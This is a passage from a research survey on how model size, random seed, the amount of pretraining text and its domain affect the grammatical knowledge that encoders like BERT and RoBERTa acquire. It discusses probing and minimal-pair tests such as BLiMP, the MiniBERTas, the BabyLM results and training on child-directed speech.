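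Small effects can change direction from one training seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter model learns grammar better if it first trains on artificial sequences of nested brackets. Across three seeds, the effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the models trained without the brackets differed from each other by up to 1.6 points. RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base is smaller than that, at 1.2 points. The two comparisons involve very different models, but a 1.2-point difference between single runs is not safe to interpret.

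### Crossing size with domain

Suppose researchers want to know whether dependency relations are easier to recover from larger encoders. They train a small and a large encoder on encyclopedia articles, and another small and large pair on dialogue transcripts. The probe scores in this example are invented.

| | Encyclopedia text | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | 80 | 84 |
| Large encoder | 90 | 86 |
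| Effect of size | +10 | +2 |

Size adds 10 points with encyclopedia text but only 2 with dialogue. Researchers who used only one of these would be wrong to generalize their result to the other, even if they measured it correctly. With dialogue alone, for example, they might conclude that size hardly matters.

When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction. Its size here is

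(90 − 80) − (86 − 84) = 8 points

Averages can hide that the effect of training domain depends on model size. Training on dialogue rather than encyclopedia text raises the small encoder's score by 4 points and lowers the large encoder's by 4. These differences cancel, and both domains average 85. Comparing the small dialogue encoder with the large encyclopedia encoder, as one might with published models, gives a difference of 6 points, which is not the effect of size in either domain.

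Finding an interaction therefore requires a crossed design, in which researchers train an encoder for every combination of the factors. Alajrami and Aletras did this with five tasks and three sizes. For object number, training the encoder to predict random numbers instead of the hidden words lowers the score by 13.5 points with 12 layers but raises it by 2 points with eight. This could mean that only the bigger encoder needs a sensible task, but the 12-layer result could also come from an unlucky run. That encoder did badly on most other tests too, and Alajrami and Aletras don't report training any combination more than once.

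Whether the 8 points in the invented example are detectable depends on how much scores vary between seeds. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each combination has n of them, the standard errors are

- effect of size in one domain: s × √(2/n)
- interaction: s × √(4/n)

The interaction is harder to measure because it involves four averages instead of two. The next table gives 95% margins of error, assuming that the standard deviation s is the same in all four combinations and that researchers estimate it from their own runs. A standard deviation of 1 is typical of the more stable grammatical tests. A range of 20 points among 25 seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5.

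| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per combination | Margin for the effect of size in one domain | Margin for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ±1.9 | ±2.7 |
| 1 | 5 | ±1.3 | ±1.9 |
| 5 | 3 | ±9.4 | ±13.3 |
| 5 | 5 | ±6.7 | ±9.5 |
| 5 | 10 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |

On a stable test, three seeds are enough to detect the 8-point interaction and just enough to distinguish the 2-point effect of size in dialogue from zero. On an unstable test, five seeds are too few to detect the interaction but ten are enough, and the 2-point effect would need nearly fifty. With one seed per combination, the researchers couldn't estimate the variation themselves and would have to use an estimate from other work.

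The margins don't account for another source of chance, the choice of test sentences. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for both sources by repeatedly drawing random samples of the seeds and test items, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result each time. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by swapping male and female pronouns in the training text: training from scratch on the altered text, or briefly training finished encoders on it. Training from scratch seemed to reduce the bias more. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the test items, in this case occupations, gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the evidence for a difference was weak.

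Where possible, researchers can reduce the noise by pairing. Sellam and colleagues compared each finished encoder with itself after the extra training. The correlation that measures bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average (p = 0.001), even though the ranges before and after overlapped. Pairing works for changes to an existing encoder, but a small and a large encoder can't share starting weights, so comparing sizes requires more seeds.

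It is also not obvious what to hold constant when comparing encoders of different sizes. Alajrami and Aletras trained their 12-layer encoders for 500,000 steps and their smaller ones for 250,000 steps with twice as many texts per step. All the encoders therefore processed the same number of texts, but the smaller ones' weights were updated half as many times. Larger encoders usually also have longer vectors, so Ferreira and colleagues' advice to test probes of several complexities applies to these comparisons, and each size needs its own untrained baseline.

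All this takes a lot of computing. Each of the 25 BERT-base models took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The invented experiment with five seeds per combination would take 90 days on the same hardware, even if the large encoders trained as quickly as BERT-base.

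## How the amount of pretraining text changes what is encoded

Xia and colleagues asked for probing studies across different amounts of text, and suitable encoders appeared the same year. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained RoBERTa-style encoders on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. To imitate BERT's training text, they sampled whole Wikipedia articles and whole books from Smashwords, a site for self-published books, in roughly constant proportions. They trained 25 encoders with different settings on each of the three smaller amounts and ten on the largest. For each amount, they kept three encoders of the same size that were best at predicting held-out text, and they named the resulting twelve the MiniBERTas.

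Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared them with RoBERTa-base, which learned from about 30 billion words, and with three untrained encoders. They used four kinds of test:

- edge probing on ten tasks
- online codelength on the same tasks
- minimal pairs from BLiMP
- fine-tuning on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding with tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage

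Fine-tuning, unlike probing, adjusts the encoder's own weights to the task.

### The learning curves

To compare tests with different scales, Zhang and colleagues converted every result except those on BLiMP to a number between 0 and 1:

normalised score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

The worst score on a task usually comes from an untrained encoder and the best from RoBERTa-base. If these are 70 and 95, an encoder that scores 90 gets a rescaled score of (90 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, with the number of pretraining words on a logarithmic scale.

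For edge probing as a whole, the curve reaches 90% of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words. Syntactic tasks (parts of speech, phrase types and dependency relations) reach that level with about 10 million, while the curve for semantic tasks is still rising slightly after 100 million. The 20 million figure is an estimate from the curve, since no encoder was pretrained on between 10 and 100 million words.

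The exception is Winograd coreference, a task with ambiguous pronouns, where scores rise clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues infer that common sense takes more text to learn than grammar does. This is plausible, but the rise depends on a single encoder, RoBERTa-base, and a task known for noisy scores. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, which the MiniBERTas were not, so the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changes the kind of text as well as the amount.

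The same caution applies to SuperGLUE. On most of its tasks, the fitted curves rise fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only one of the five curves shows any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something other than the grammatical features they probed must drive these late gains. The gains may come from knowledge of the world, or encoders trained on less text may have the grammatical information but not use it when they learn a new task.

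The codelength curve looked much like the curve for ordinary probe scores. The researchers had expected the two to differ, since a feature might be present early but become easy to extract only later. To see why the curves were similar, they split each codelength into the bits needed to encode the labels with a fully trained probe and the remainder, which reflects how hard the labels were to learn. The first part varied far more between encoders, so the total mostly followed the ordinary probe's loss. The remainder was not useful by itself, because it was usually smallest for untrained encoders, from which the probe could learn hardly anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ease of extraction improves with more text at a different rate from probe scores.

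### Minimal pairs improve more slowly

Zhang and colleagues also published every encoder's unnormalised BLiMP scores. The table gives the average score of the three MiniBERTas trained on each amount of text, for BLiMP as a whole and for five of its twelve categories. The last column shows how often a single person agrees with the labels.

| Phenomenon | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | RoBERTa-base | People |
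|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner and noun | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Moved question words and similar | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

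Encoders have nearly finished learning agreement between neighbouring words, as in *these cats*, after 10 million words. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is very common in text and usually local, while moved question words are rarer and often far from the gap they leave. For moved question words and islands, they place 90% of the possible improvement between 1 million and 100 million words. The scores in the table rise more slowly. On islands, the encoders gain 12.7 points up to 100 million words, and RoBERTa-base scores another 18.7 points higher.

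Accuracy on quantifiers hardly improves with more pretraining text. The encoders trained on 1 million words do better than those trained on 100 million, and even RoBERTa-base scores 17 points below people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contrasts like *Nobody ate more than two cookies* versus *Nobody ate at least two cookies* require a subtle sense of what speakers mean. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a decoder, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, which scores well below chance on one of BLiMP's quantifier sets.

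BLiMP and edge probing also give different results for the smallest amount of text, 1 million words. Edge-probing scores rise fastest at around that amount, but encoders trained on it score only 9 points above guessing on BLiMP. Part of the early gain in edge probing may therefore come from vectors that make words and their neighbours easier for the probe to recognise, rather than from grammar the encoder can apply in its own predictions.

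### Whole trees take more text than labels

The structural probe has to find the links itself, unlike edge probes. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) ran it on the MiniBERTas and also fine-tuned each encoder as a parser. The table gives averages. For the share of links recovered (UUAS), it also gives the lowest and highest scores of the three encoders in brackets.

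| Pretraining text | Links recovered by the probe | Root found by the probe | Fine-tuned parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 56.2 (55.8–57.0) | 57.0 | 65.5 |
| 10 million | 61.2 (60.1–62.0) | 69.4 | 79.9 |
| 100 million | 69.3 (68.5–70.0) | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| 1 billion | 73.6 (70.8–77.2) | 84.2 | 85.7 |

The structural probe's recovery of links improves most between 10 million and 100 million words. By 100 million words, the edge-probing curve for syntax has nearly levelled off. An encoder can thus make the relation between two given words easy to identify well before the tree can be recovered from its vectors. The fine-tuned parser gains little after 100 million words, perhaps because fine-tuning can reorganise the encoder's information, while the structural probe has to use it as it is.

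The gain from 100 million to 1 billion words is less certain. The three encoders trained on 1 billion words differ by 6.5 points, more than the average gain itself, even though two of them predict hidden words almost equally well. The lowest of the three beats the best encoder trained on 100 million words by less than a point. The figures for 1 million words should also be read with caution, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report probing layer 7 of every encoder, but the ones trained on 1 million words have only six layers.

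More pretraining text did not reliably improve scores on SyntaxGym, a set of behavioural tests. One encoder trained on 100 million words outscored all three trained on 1 billion, but another trained on the same 100 million scored 15 points lower. In one group of tests, a model should give a full stop a lower probability after *Because the students did not like the material* than after the same words without *Because*. The encoders trained on 1 billion words did worse on this group than those trained on 10 million.

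The scoring method may partly explain these results. To imitate a decoder, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues hid every word to the right of the one being predicted. Pretraining hides only scattered tokens, so the encoder was not trained on long runs of blanks. The results are therefore weaker evidence about syntax than those from BLiMP, which hides only one token at a time.

### Having a feature and preferring it

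Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues had built the MiniBERTas to study the second explanation for the slow rise on SuperGLUE, that encoders have features they don't use. Their test, MSGS, measures which of two rules an encoder learns when its training examples fit both.

MSGS tests whether a fine-tuned encoder follows a grammatical rule or a surface rule when both fit its training data. In one task, class 1 contains sentences like *The guest who sings is leaving*, and class 0 contains sentences like *A guest who is singing leaves*. The encoder could learn the grammatical rule that the main verb ends in *-ing* in class 1, or the surface rule that class 1 sentences contain *the*. The two rules give different answers on test sentences such as *A guest who sings is leaving*, which belongs to class 1 by the grammatical rule and to class 0 by the surface rule. MSGS pairs four grammatical features with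 five surface ones to make 20 such tasks, and its test sentences come from different templates than its training sentences. The score runs from −1, for always following the surface rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one.

This comparison makes sense only if the encoder can detect both features, so Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned it on each feature separately, with no competing rule. Most encoders learned most features almost perfectly. But encoders pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two grammatical features: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and whether it is built like *Sue is eager to sleep* or like *Sue is likely to sleep*.

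When both rules fitted, all the MiniBERTas clearly favoured the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The results also depended on the surface feature, as the encoders relied very little on sentence length but heavily on capital letters at the start of every word.

A further experiment shows a trend among the MiniBERTas themselves, whereas RoBERTa-base's lead could be due to its different pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a few training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Encoders pretrained on 1 billion words generally switched to that rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences were replaced. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched.

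More pretraining text therefore makes encoders more inclined to rely on grammar when they learn a new task, even long after they can detect the features involved. Premise 4 is about an encoder's own predictions, not how it learns new tasks, but this result illustrates the same gap between the information an encoder has and the information it uses.

### Text, size or training time?

The MiniBERTas differ in size as well as in the amount of text they were trained on. Those trained on 1 million words have 6 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and 45 million parameters. The others have 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters. Warstadt and colleagues tried smaller sizes because large networks tend to memorise small corpora. This makes it fair to compare what each amount of text can achieve with a suitable network, but we can't tell how much of the improvement from 1 million to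 10 million words comes from the text and how much from the larger network. The models trained on 10 million words or more are all the same size, and their BLiMP scores still rise by 6.4 points from 10 million to 100 million words and by 3.4 points from there to 1 billion.

Normalised scores can also make the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. In the example with scores between 70 and 95, an encoder with 90% of the attainable improvement scores 92.5, so it makes 7.5 errors per hundred items, 50% more than the best encoder's 5. "Attainable" means only what the best encoder in the study attained. Normalising also enlarges small differences, so a few points on Winograd coreference can take up as much of the graph as 25 points on another task.

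A harder problem is that an encoder can be trained on the same text many times. Zhang and colleagues discuss a result from Raffel and colleagues on T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder. T5 models pretrained on about 500 million words of distinct text did about as well on SuperGLUE as models pretrained on 34 billion. Every model processed the same total amount of text, so the first group processed each passage almost 70 times. The MiniBERTas were trained only until they stopped improving on held-out text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, within limits, the number of training steps may matter more than the amount of distinct text. If so, part of the apparent need for billions of words is a need for longer training.

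### Matching BERT with 100 million words

Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, tested this more directly. They trained encoders on the British National Corpus (BNC), 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English chosen to represent many kinds of writing and speech. Their encoder is about the size of BERT-base but has an improved architecture. It processed as many tokens in training as BERT had, which took about 1,000 passes over the corpus. They also trained versions for a quarter as long and twice as long, and one on 100 million words of Wikipedia and books.

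| Encoder | Training text | Edge probing, five tasks | BLiMP | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3 billion words | 93.8 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| New design | 100 million, Wikipedia and books | 95.3 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| New design | 100 million, BNC | 95.3 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| New design, a quarter of the training | 100 million, BNC | 95.0 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| New design, twice the training | 100 million, BNC | 95.3 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
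| Untrained | none | 73.1 | 50.0 | 59.5 |

The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning the encoder to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With a thirtieth of BERT's text, the new encoder matches or beats BERT on two of the three measures and comes within a point on BLiMP. A variant that hides whole stretches of text in training also reaches 84.2 on BLiMP. The edge-probing lead over BERT may be partly an artefact, because the new architecture, unlike BERT's, lets the probe weigh what each layer adds.

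The MiniBERTas trained on 100 million words average 78.4 on BLiMP, while the new design scores 82.0 after training on the same amount of similar text. The learning curves of 2020 therefore describe one training recipe, and the number of words a model needs to reach a given score can change with the recipe. Samuel and colleagues found that adjusting how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero raised the BLiMP score by 0.7 points. They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain some of the earlier disappointing results from small corpora.

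Training time matters less in these results than the T5 comparison might suggest, at least for grammar. Cutting it to a quarter lowers edge probing scores by 0.3 points and BLiMP scores by 0.2. But a quarter of the usual training is still about 250 passes over the corpus, so the experiment covers only the range where repetition has largely stopped helping. The exception is a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words, where accuracy rises from 58.6% with a quarter of the usual training to 65.3% with twice the usual amount. Extra passes over the same text may therefore help models use sentence structure even when probing scores barely change.

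The BNC encoder still does poorly on some tasks. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it scores 59.2%, where guessing gives 50%. This fits the idea that world knowledge takes more text to learn than grammar does, but the low score may also be because COPA has only a few hundred examples for fine-tuning.

More diverse pretraining text can partly make up for having less of it. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), French encoders trained on text chosen for its diversity did better on two tasks than an encoder that had considerably more text and more training steps. Their advantage over encoders trained on randomly chosen text had disappeared by 400 million tokens.

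### The BabyLM results

The annual BabyLM competition has produced many more models of this kind since 2023. Its main tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words of training text, which is closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth edition, which keeps these limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

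Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compare some of the winners with the MiniBERTas. ELC-BERT, an encoder that won in 2023, scores 80% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 85% with 100 million. It therefore does as well with 10 million words as the best MiniBERTa with 100 million, and about as well with 100 million as RoBERTa-base with 30 billion. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill gaps and to predict the next word, reaches 86% with 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models do much of their learning within the first 10 million words. This seems right for BLiMP, where ELC-BERT gains 30 points over guessing with the first 10 million words and 5 more with the next 90 million.

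Developers could train these models on the same text as many times as they liked. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe a new rule limiting training to the equivalent of ten passes over the full allowance. They introduced it partly because more passes had improved the 2024 entries, which favoured teams with more computers. The 2025 winners score 71% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 77% with 100 million, well below their predecessors, although both build on GPT-BERT's architecture.

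This suggests that repetition accounted for a good part of the earlier scores, but the comparison is loose. The training methods also changed, and the winner with 100 million words was not the best model available under the new rule, since versions of GPT-BERT that Charpentier and colleagues retrained for ten passes had a higher average score on the language tasks. The most likely interpretation of these scores and the BNC results is that going from ten passes to a few hundred helps a great deal and going further helps very little.

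The difference between grammar and broader understanding has also persisted. Some of the 2025 models trained on 100 million words score about as well on BLiMP as a Llama decoder with 70 billion parameters, but none comes close to it or to people on the fine-tuned understanding tasks.

The gap between having a grammatical feature and preferring it also remains. On MSGS, ELC-BERT scores −0.01 when trained on 10 million words and 0.10 when trained on 100 million, so even the 100-million-word version barely favours grammatical rules over surface ones. Most other entries in 2023 scored below zero. A better recipe let an encoder trained on 100 million words match RoBERTa-base on minimal pairs, but gave it only a slight preference for grammar when learning something new. The organisers dropped MSGS after that year, so it is unknown whether the stronger encoders that followed would do better.

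## How the domain of the pretraining text changes what is encoded

Domain means the kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles, news or speech to children. The effect of domain is easy to confuse with that of quantity, because developers who want more text usually have to find new sources, as RoBERTa's developers did. To isolate it, researchers have to change the kind of text while keeping the amount and the training recipe the same.

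### Wikipedia, news and stories

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, ran this experiment with RoBERTa-base. They trained one encoder on English Wikipedia (12 GB), one on about as much news and one on about as much story-like web text. They also trained a reference encoder on 205 GB of mixed text, close to RoBERTa's original collection. They saved copies of each encoder at different stages of training, called checkpoints, with 62 for the reference encoder and between 52 and 71 for each of the others.

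They tested every checkpoint in five ways.

| What the test measures | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical labels | Linear probe trained on annotated sentences | the part of speech of each word |
| Grammatical contrasts | BLiMP, with no probe | *These casseroles disgust Kayla* against *These casseroles disgusts Kayla* |
| Facts | The encoder fills a gap | *A Turing machine handles … on a strip of tape* (*symbols*) |
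| Common sense | Mostly comparing sentence scores | *Money can be used for buying cars* against *Money can be used for buying stars* |
| Reasoning | The encoder picks one of a few words for a gap | *A chicken … has horns* (*never*) |

In the reference encoder, the linear probes reached 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training, and BLiMP scores did so within 36%. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the training to reach that level. The encoder improved little on many reasoning tests, and its accuracy at identifying the larger of two objects was still at chance when training ended.

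In all three domains, the encoders learned grammar before facts and common sense, but their final scores differed. Domain had little effect on the linear probes, more on BLiMP and most on factual recall. The encoder trained on stories learned facts very slowly. It also did worst on most tests of common sense, even though researchers often use stories to study common sense.

Liu and colleagues point out that the factual test questions came from Wikipedia, which might explain why the Wikipedia encoder learned the answers faster than the news encoder. Questions drawn from news reports might have reversed that result. They also trained only one encoder per corpus, so small differences between domains could be due to the random seed.

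### How a trained probe can hide differences

Liu and colleagues suggest that domain affected BLiMP more than the linear probes because the probes are themselves trained. Suppose an encoder trained on stories has rarely processed financial news, and its vectors for words like *shares* and *bonds* separate nouns from verbs poorly. A probe trained on thousands of tagged newspaper sentences can find any directions in those vectors that still distinguish the two, and can memorise the usual tags of common words. BLiMP involves no such training, so its score depends entirely on predictions the encoder learned in pretraining.

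If this is right, similar probe scores are weak evidence that encoders from different domains encode grammar equally well. They show only that a probe with that much labelled data can recover the property equally well from each. Codelength, or a probe trained on a few hundred examples, should be more sensitive, because both reflect how much the probe had to learn. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, probes with an intermediate layer scored far higher than linear ones even on an encoder with random weights, in some cases close to their highest scores. Such a probe leaves little room for pretraining in any domain to raise the score.

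It is plausible that the probe hides differences between domains, but the experiment doesn't test this. If it does hide them, the differences should grow as the probe's training data is reduced step by step, which one could check. BLiMP and the part-of-speech probe also measure different things. BLiMP includes islands and other phenomena that the MiniBERTas learned slowly, whereas part of speech is easy to recover from almost any encoder.

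### More text or more kinds of text?

Liu and colleagues also compared encoders trained on 4 GB of Wikipedia, all 12 GB of it, and a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories. Going from 4 GB to 12 GB of Wikipedia made little difference on any type of test, including factual recall. The encoder trained on the mixture generally learned faster and finished with better scores on every type of test. Liu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training text might matter more than its quantity.

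The small gain on grammar from more Wikipedia text is unsurprising. At BERT's ratio of words to gigabytes, 4 GB is about 800 million words, and the MiniBERTas' probe scores had nearly levelled off well before that. The result for facts is more surprising, because the smaller sample left out two thirds of the text the questions came from.

The case for diversity is weaker, because the mixture was both more varied than the full Wikipedia and three times as large. The number of passes through the data also differed. If every encoder trained for the planned million steps, there were about 140 passes through the 4 GB sample, 47 through the full Wikipedia and 16 through the mixture. A 12 GB mixture with 4 GB from each source would have separated the effect of diversity from that of size.

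### Speech to children

A much smaller experiment did match the sizes. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a RoBERTa-style encoder with only 8 million parameters, on about 5 million words of transcribed American speech to children aged one to six. For comparison, they trained the same network on Wikipedia and on news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren. They tested the encoders on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs modelled on BLiMP. Its word lists are balanced so that the words are about equally frequent in the three corpora.

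The encoders trained on simplified news scored 79.0% on average, those trained on speech to children 77.2%, and those trained on Wikipedia 73.0%. The Wikipedia encoders did particularly badly on pairs involving questions, which make up at least 40% of the sentences in the speech corpus but at most 1% of those in Wikipedia. Part of their deficit therefore comes from the near absence of questions in their training data rather than from a general weakness in grammar.

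When Huebner and colleagues combined all three domains, the score rose to 83.8%, compared with 78.9% for a collection of the same size drawn only from Wikipedia. This is better evidence that diversity helps than the result from the 36 GB mixture. But the combined text also contained questions and simpler sentences, which might have raised the score even if diversity itself had no effect.

The order of the text also mattered. Encoders trained first on speech to children and then on simplified news reached 80.3%, while the reverse order gave 74.3%. When Wikipedia replaced the speech to children, order made no significant difference (77.8% and 78.4%). This suggests that speech to children can be a useful starting point for learning from more complex text.

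BabyBERTa is best known for nearly matching RoBERTa-base (80.5% against 81.0%) with 6,000 times fewer words of training text, but that result depends on the scoring method. Huebner and colleagues scored whole sentences with no words hidden. RoBERTa's training leaves some of the words to be predicted visible, so it can learn to copy a word from the input. This makes its scores on unhidden words less informative. BabyBERTa's training omits this step. When tokens were hidden one at a time, the usual method, BabyBERTa scored 78.0% and RoBERTa-base 90.2%. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between domains, because all the small encoders were trained in the same way.

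Later studies have not consistently found an advantage for speech to children. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained encoders and decoders on speech to children or on equally large samples of Wikipedia. Their English encoders scored about the same on Zorro (66% for speech, 67% for Wikipedia) and on BLiMP (59% for both). Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, trained BabyBERTa on 2.5 million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia. The two studies got opposite results on CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement.

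| Encoders | Language | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padovani and colleagues | English | 57 | 63 |
| Padovani and colleagues | French | 59 | 69 |
| Binyamin and Sulem | English | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Binyamin and Sulem | French | 59.5 | 51.0 |

The encoders trained on speech to children scored almost the same in both studies. The disagreement comes from the Wikipedia encoders, which were barely better than guessing in the later study. Both studies used similar amounts of French text, so quantity can't explain this. The studies differed in network size and training settings, and one of these differences may have made it harder to learn from Wikipedia's much longer sentences. If so, the apparent benefit of speech to children in the later study comes from a failure to learn from Wikipedia.

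Binyamin and Sulem found that pretraining on Wikipedia gave a clear advantage on tasks involving meaning. After fine-tuning, the English BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia scored 45.6 on questions about short passages, compared with 23.4 for the one trained on speech. Those passages come from Wikipedia, so this result again favours the encoder pretrained on the same domain. The gap was smaller on sentence inference, where the Wikipedia model scored 61.7% and the speech model 55.7%.

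Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, used a larger corpus of 29 million words with RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. They compared child-directed speech with film subtitles, Wikipedia and a mixture, and concluded that child-directed speech was not uniquely valuable. Bazin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern across the studies they reviewed. They add that the studies are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on how much of a realistic corpus should be speech to children, or even speech at all.

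The more important distinction may be between speech and writing. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on ordinary text and on text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then tested whether they could choose the verb that fits a sentence. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 13.0 points for speech to children, and the drop was not significantly different for conversation between adults. Compared with speech to children, the drop was 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for a mixture of books, periodicals and other writing. These differences are small, but they suggest that the apparent benefit of speech to children may come from conversation in general.

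### An encyclopedia against a mixture

An average score can also hide that different corpora help with different tasks. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the 2026 BabyLM corpus, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simplified Wikipedia articles. They trained pairs of decoders on 10 million or 37 million words of each corpus, keeping the architecture and training recipe the same within each pair.

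The main comparison uses decoders with 58 million parameters, trained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from both the text and the predictions of larger "teacher" models. Here, the teachers were trained on the same corpus as their student. The table gives the BabyLM student's score minus the Britannica student's, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across two seeds.

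| Test | 10 million words | 37 million words |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +7.64 ± 0.79 | +10.55 ± 0.33 |
| Supplement to BLiMP | +10.83 ± 0.86 | +7.08 ± 1.89 |
| Entity tracking | −19.63 ± 3.73 | −4.88 ± 0.25 |

Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow a series of changes, such as objects being moved between boxes, and pick the correct description of the result. Britannica articles average 1,089 words, while BabyLM documents average fewer than nine. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long passages on one topic better prepare a model to track entities, but they have no evidence of the mechanism.

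The result for grammar is much more secure than the one for entity tracking. Models trained on BabyLM text scored 6 to 11 points higher on BLiMP than those trained on Britannica in all 20 comparisons, which covered teachers and students, both amounts of text and both seeds. BabyLM text yields 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, but the models trained on it still led by 5.5 to 7.5 points when Vaira and colleagues matched the number of training steps. On entity tracking, the Britannica models scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the size of their lead was unstable. Without distillation, the 10-million-word Britannica student led by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other. With distillation, the Britannica student's score fell from 37.1% to 21.8% with more training text, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

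On a test of basic world knowledge, Liu and colleagues' encoders scored close to 50% with both corpora, no better than guessing, even though one corpus was an encyclopedia. The effect of domain on factual recall may therefore appear only with far more text.

The study can't show which property of the BabyLM corpus helped with grammar, because its text is more varied and more recent than Britannica's and has much shorter sentences, which are also closer in length to BLiMP's. The study also tested decoders and trained no probes, so it can't show whether the grammatical information is missing from the Britannica models' vectors or is present but has less influence on their predictions.

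### Biomedical text

Developers often train encoders for a specialised field on text from that field. In *The Effects of In-Domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT*, Sanchez and Zhang (2022) trained BERT-style encoders from scratch on 4, 8 and 12 GB of biomedical articles, then fine-tuned them on three biomedical tasks. They compared these encoders with the original BERT-base, which was pretrained on general text, and averaged each score over five fine-tuning runs.

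| Task | BERT-base | 4 GB | 8 GB | 12 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of diseases | 84.3 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Classifying cancer research | 79.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| Answering research questions | 54.4 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 55.2 |

The biomedical encoders did better on the first two tasks but showed no clear advantage on the third. As with Wikipedia, tripling the text from the same domain made little difference. Even after a single pass over the 4 GB corpus, the encoder scored 87.0 on disease names, 2.7 points above BERT-base.

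Part of this gain may come from the tokenizer. Sanchez and Zhang built a new vocabulary from the biomedical articles, and only 52% of it overlaps with BERT's. The new vocabulary keeps words like *gastrointestinal* whole, while a general vocabulary would split them into pieces. The encoder starts with a single vector for each such word, which might help it recognise medical terms even if it encodes grammar no better. The scores also come from fine-tuning, so they don't show how much a probe could have extracted from the encoder's vectors before fine-tuning.

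### The domain of the probe's own data

Like the pretraining text, the sentences used to train a probe and those used to test it each have a domain. If an encoder pretrained on Wikipedia does better than one pretrained on conversation, this may be because the test sentences resemble Wikipedia.

Testing each model on material from both domains can separate these effects. Padovani and colleagues (2025) did this for decoders, without a probe. They built two versions of the agreement test, choosing words by their frequency in speech to children for one and by their frequency in Wikipedia for the other. All the words occurred in both corpora. The table gives the results for French.

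| Pretraining text | Test words chosen from speech to children | Test words chosen from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 78 | 67 |
| Wikipedia | 86 | 88 |

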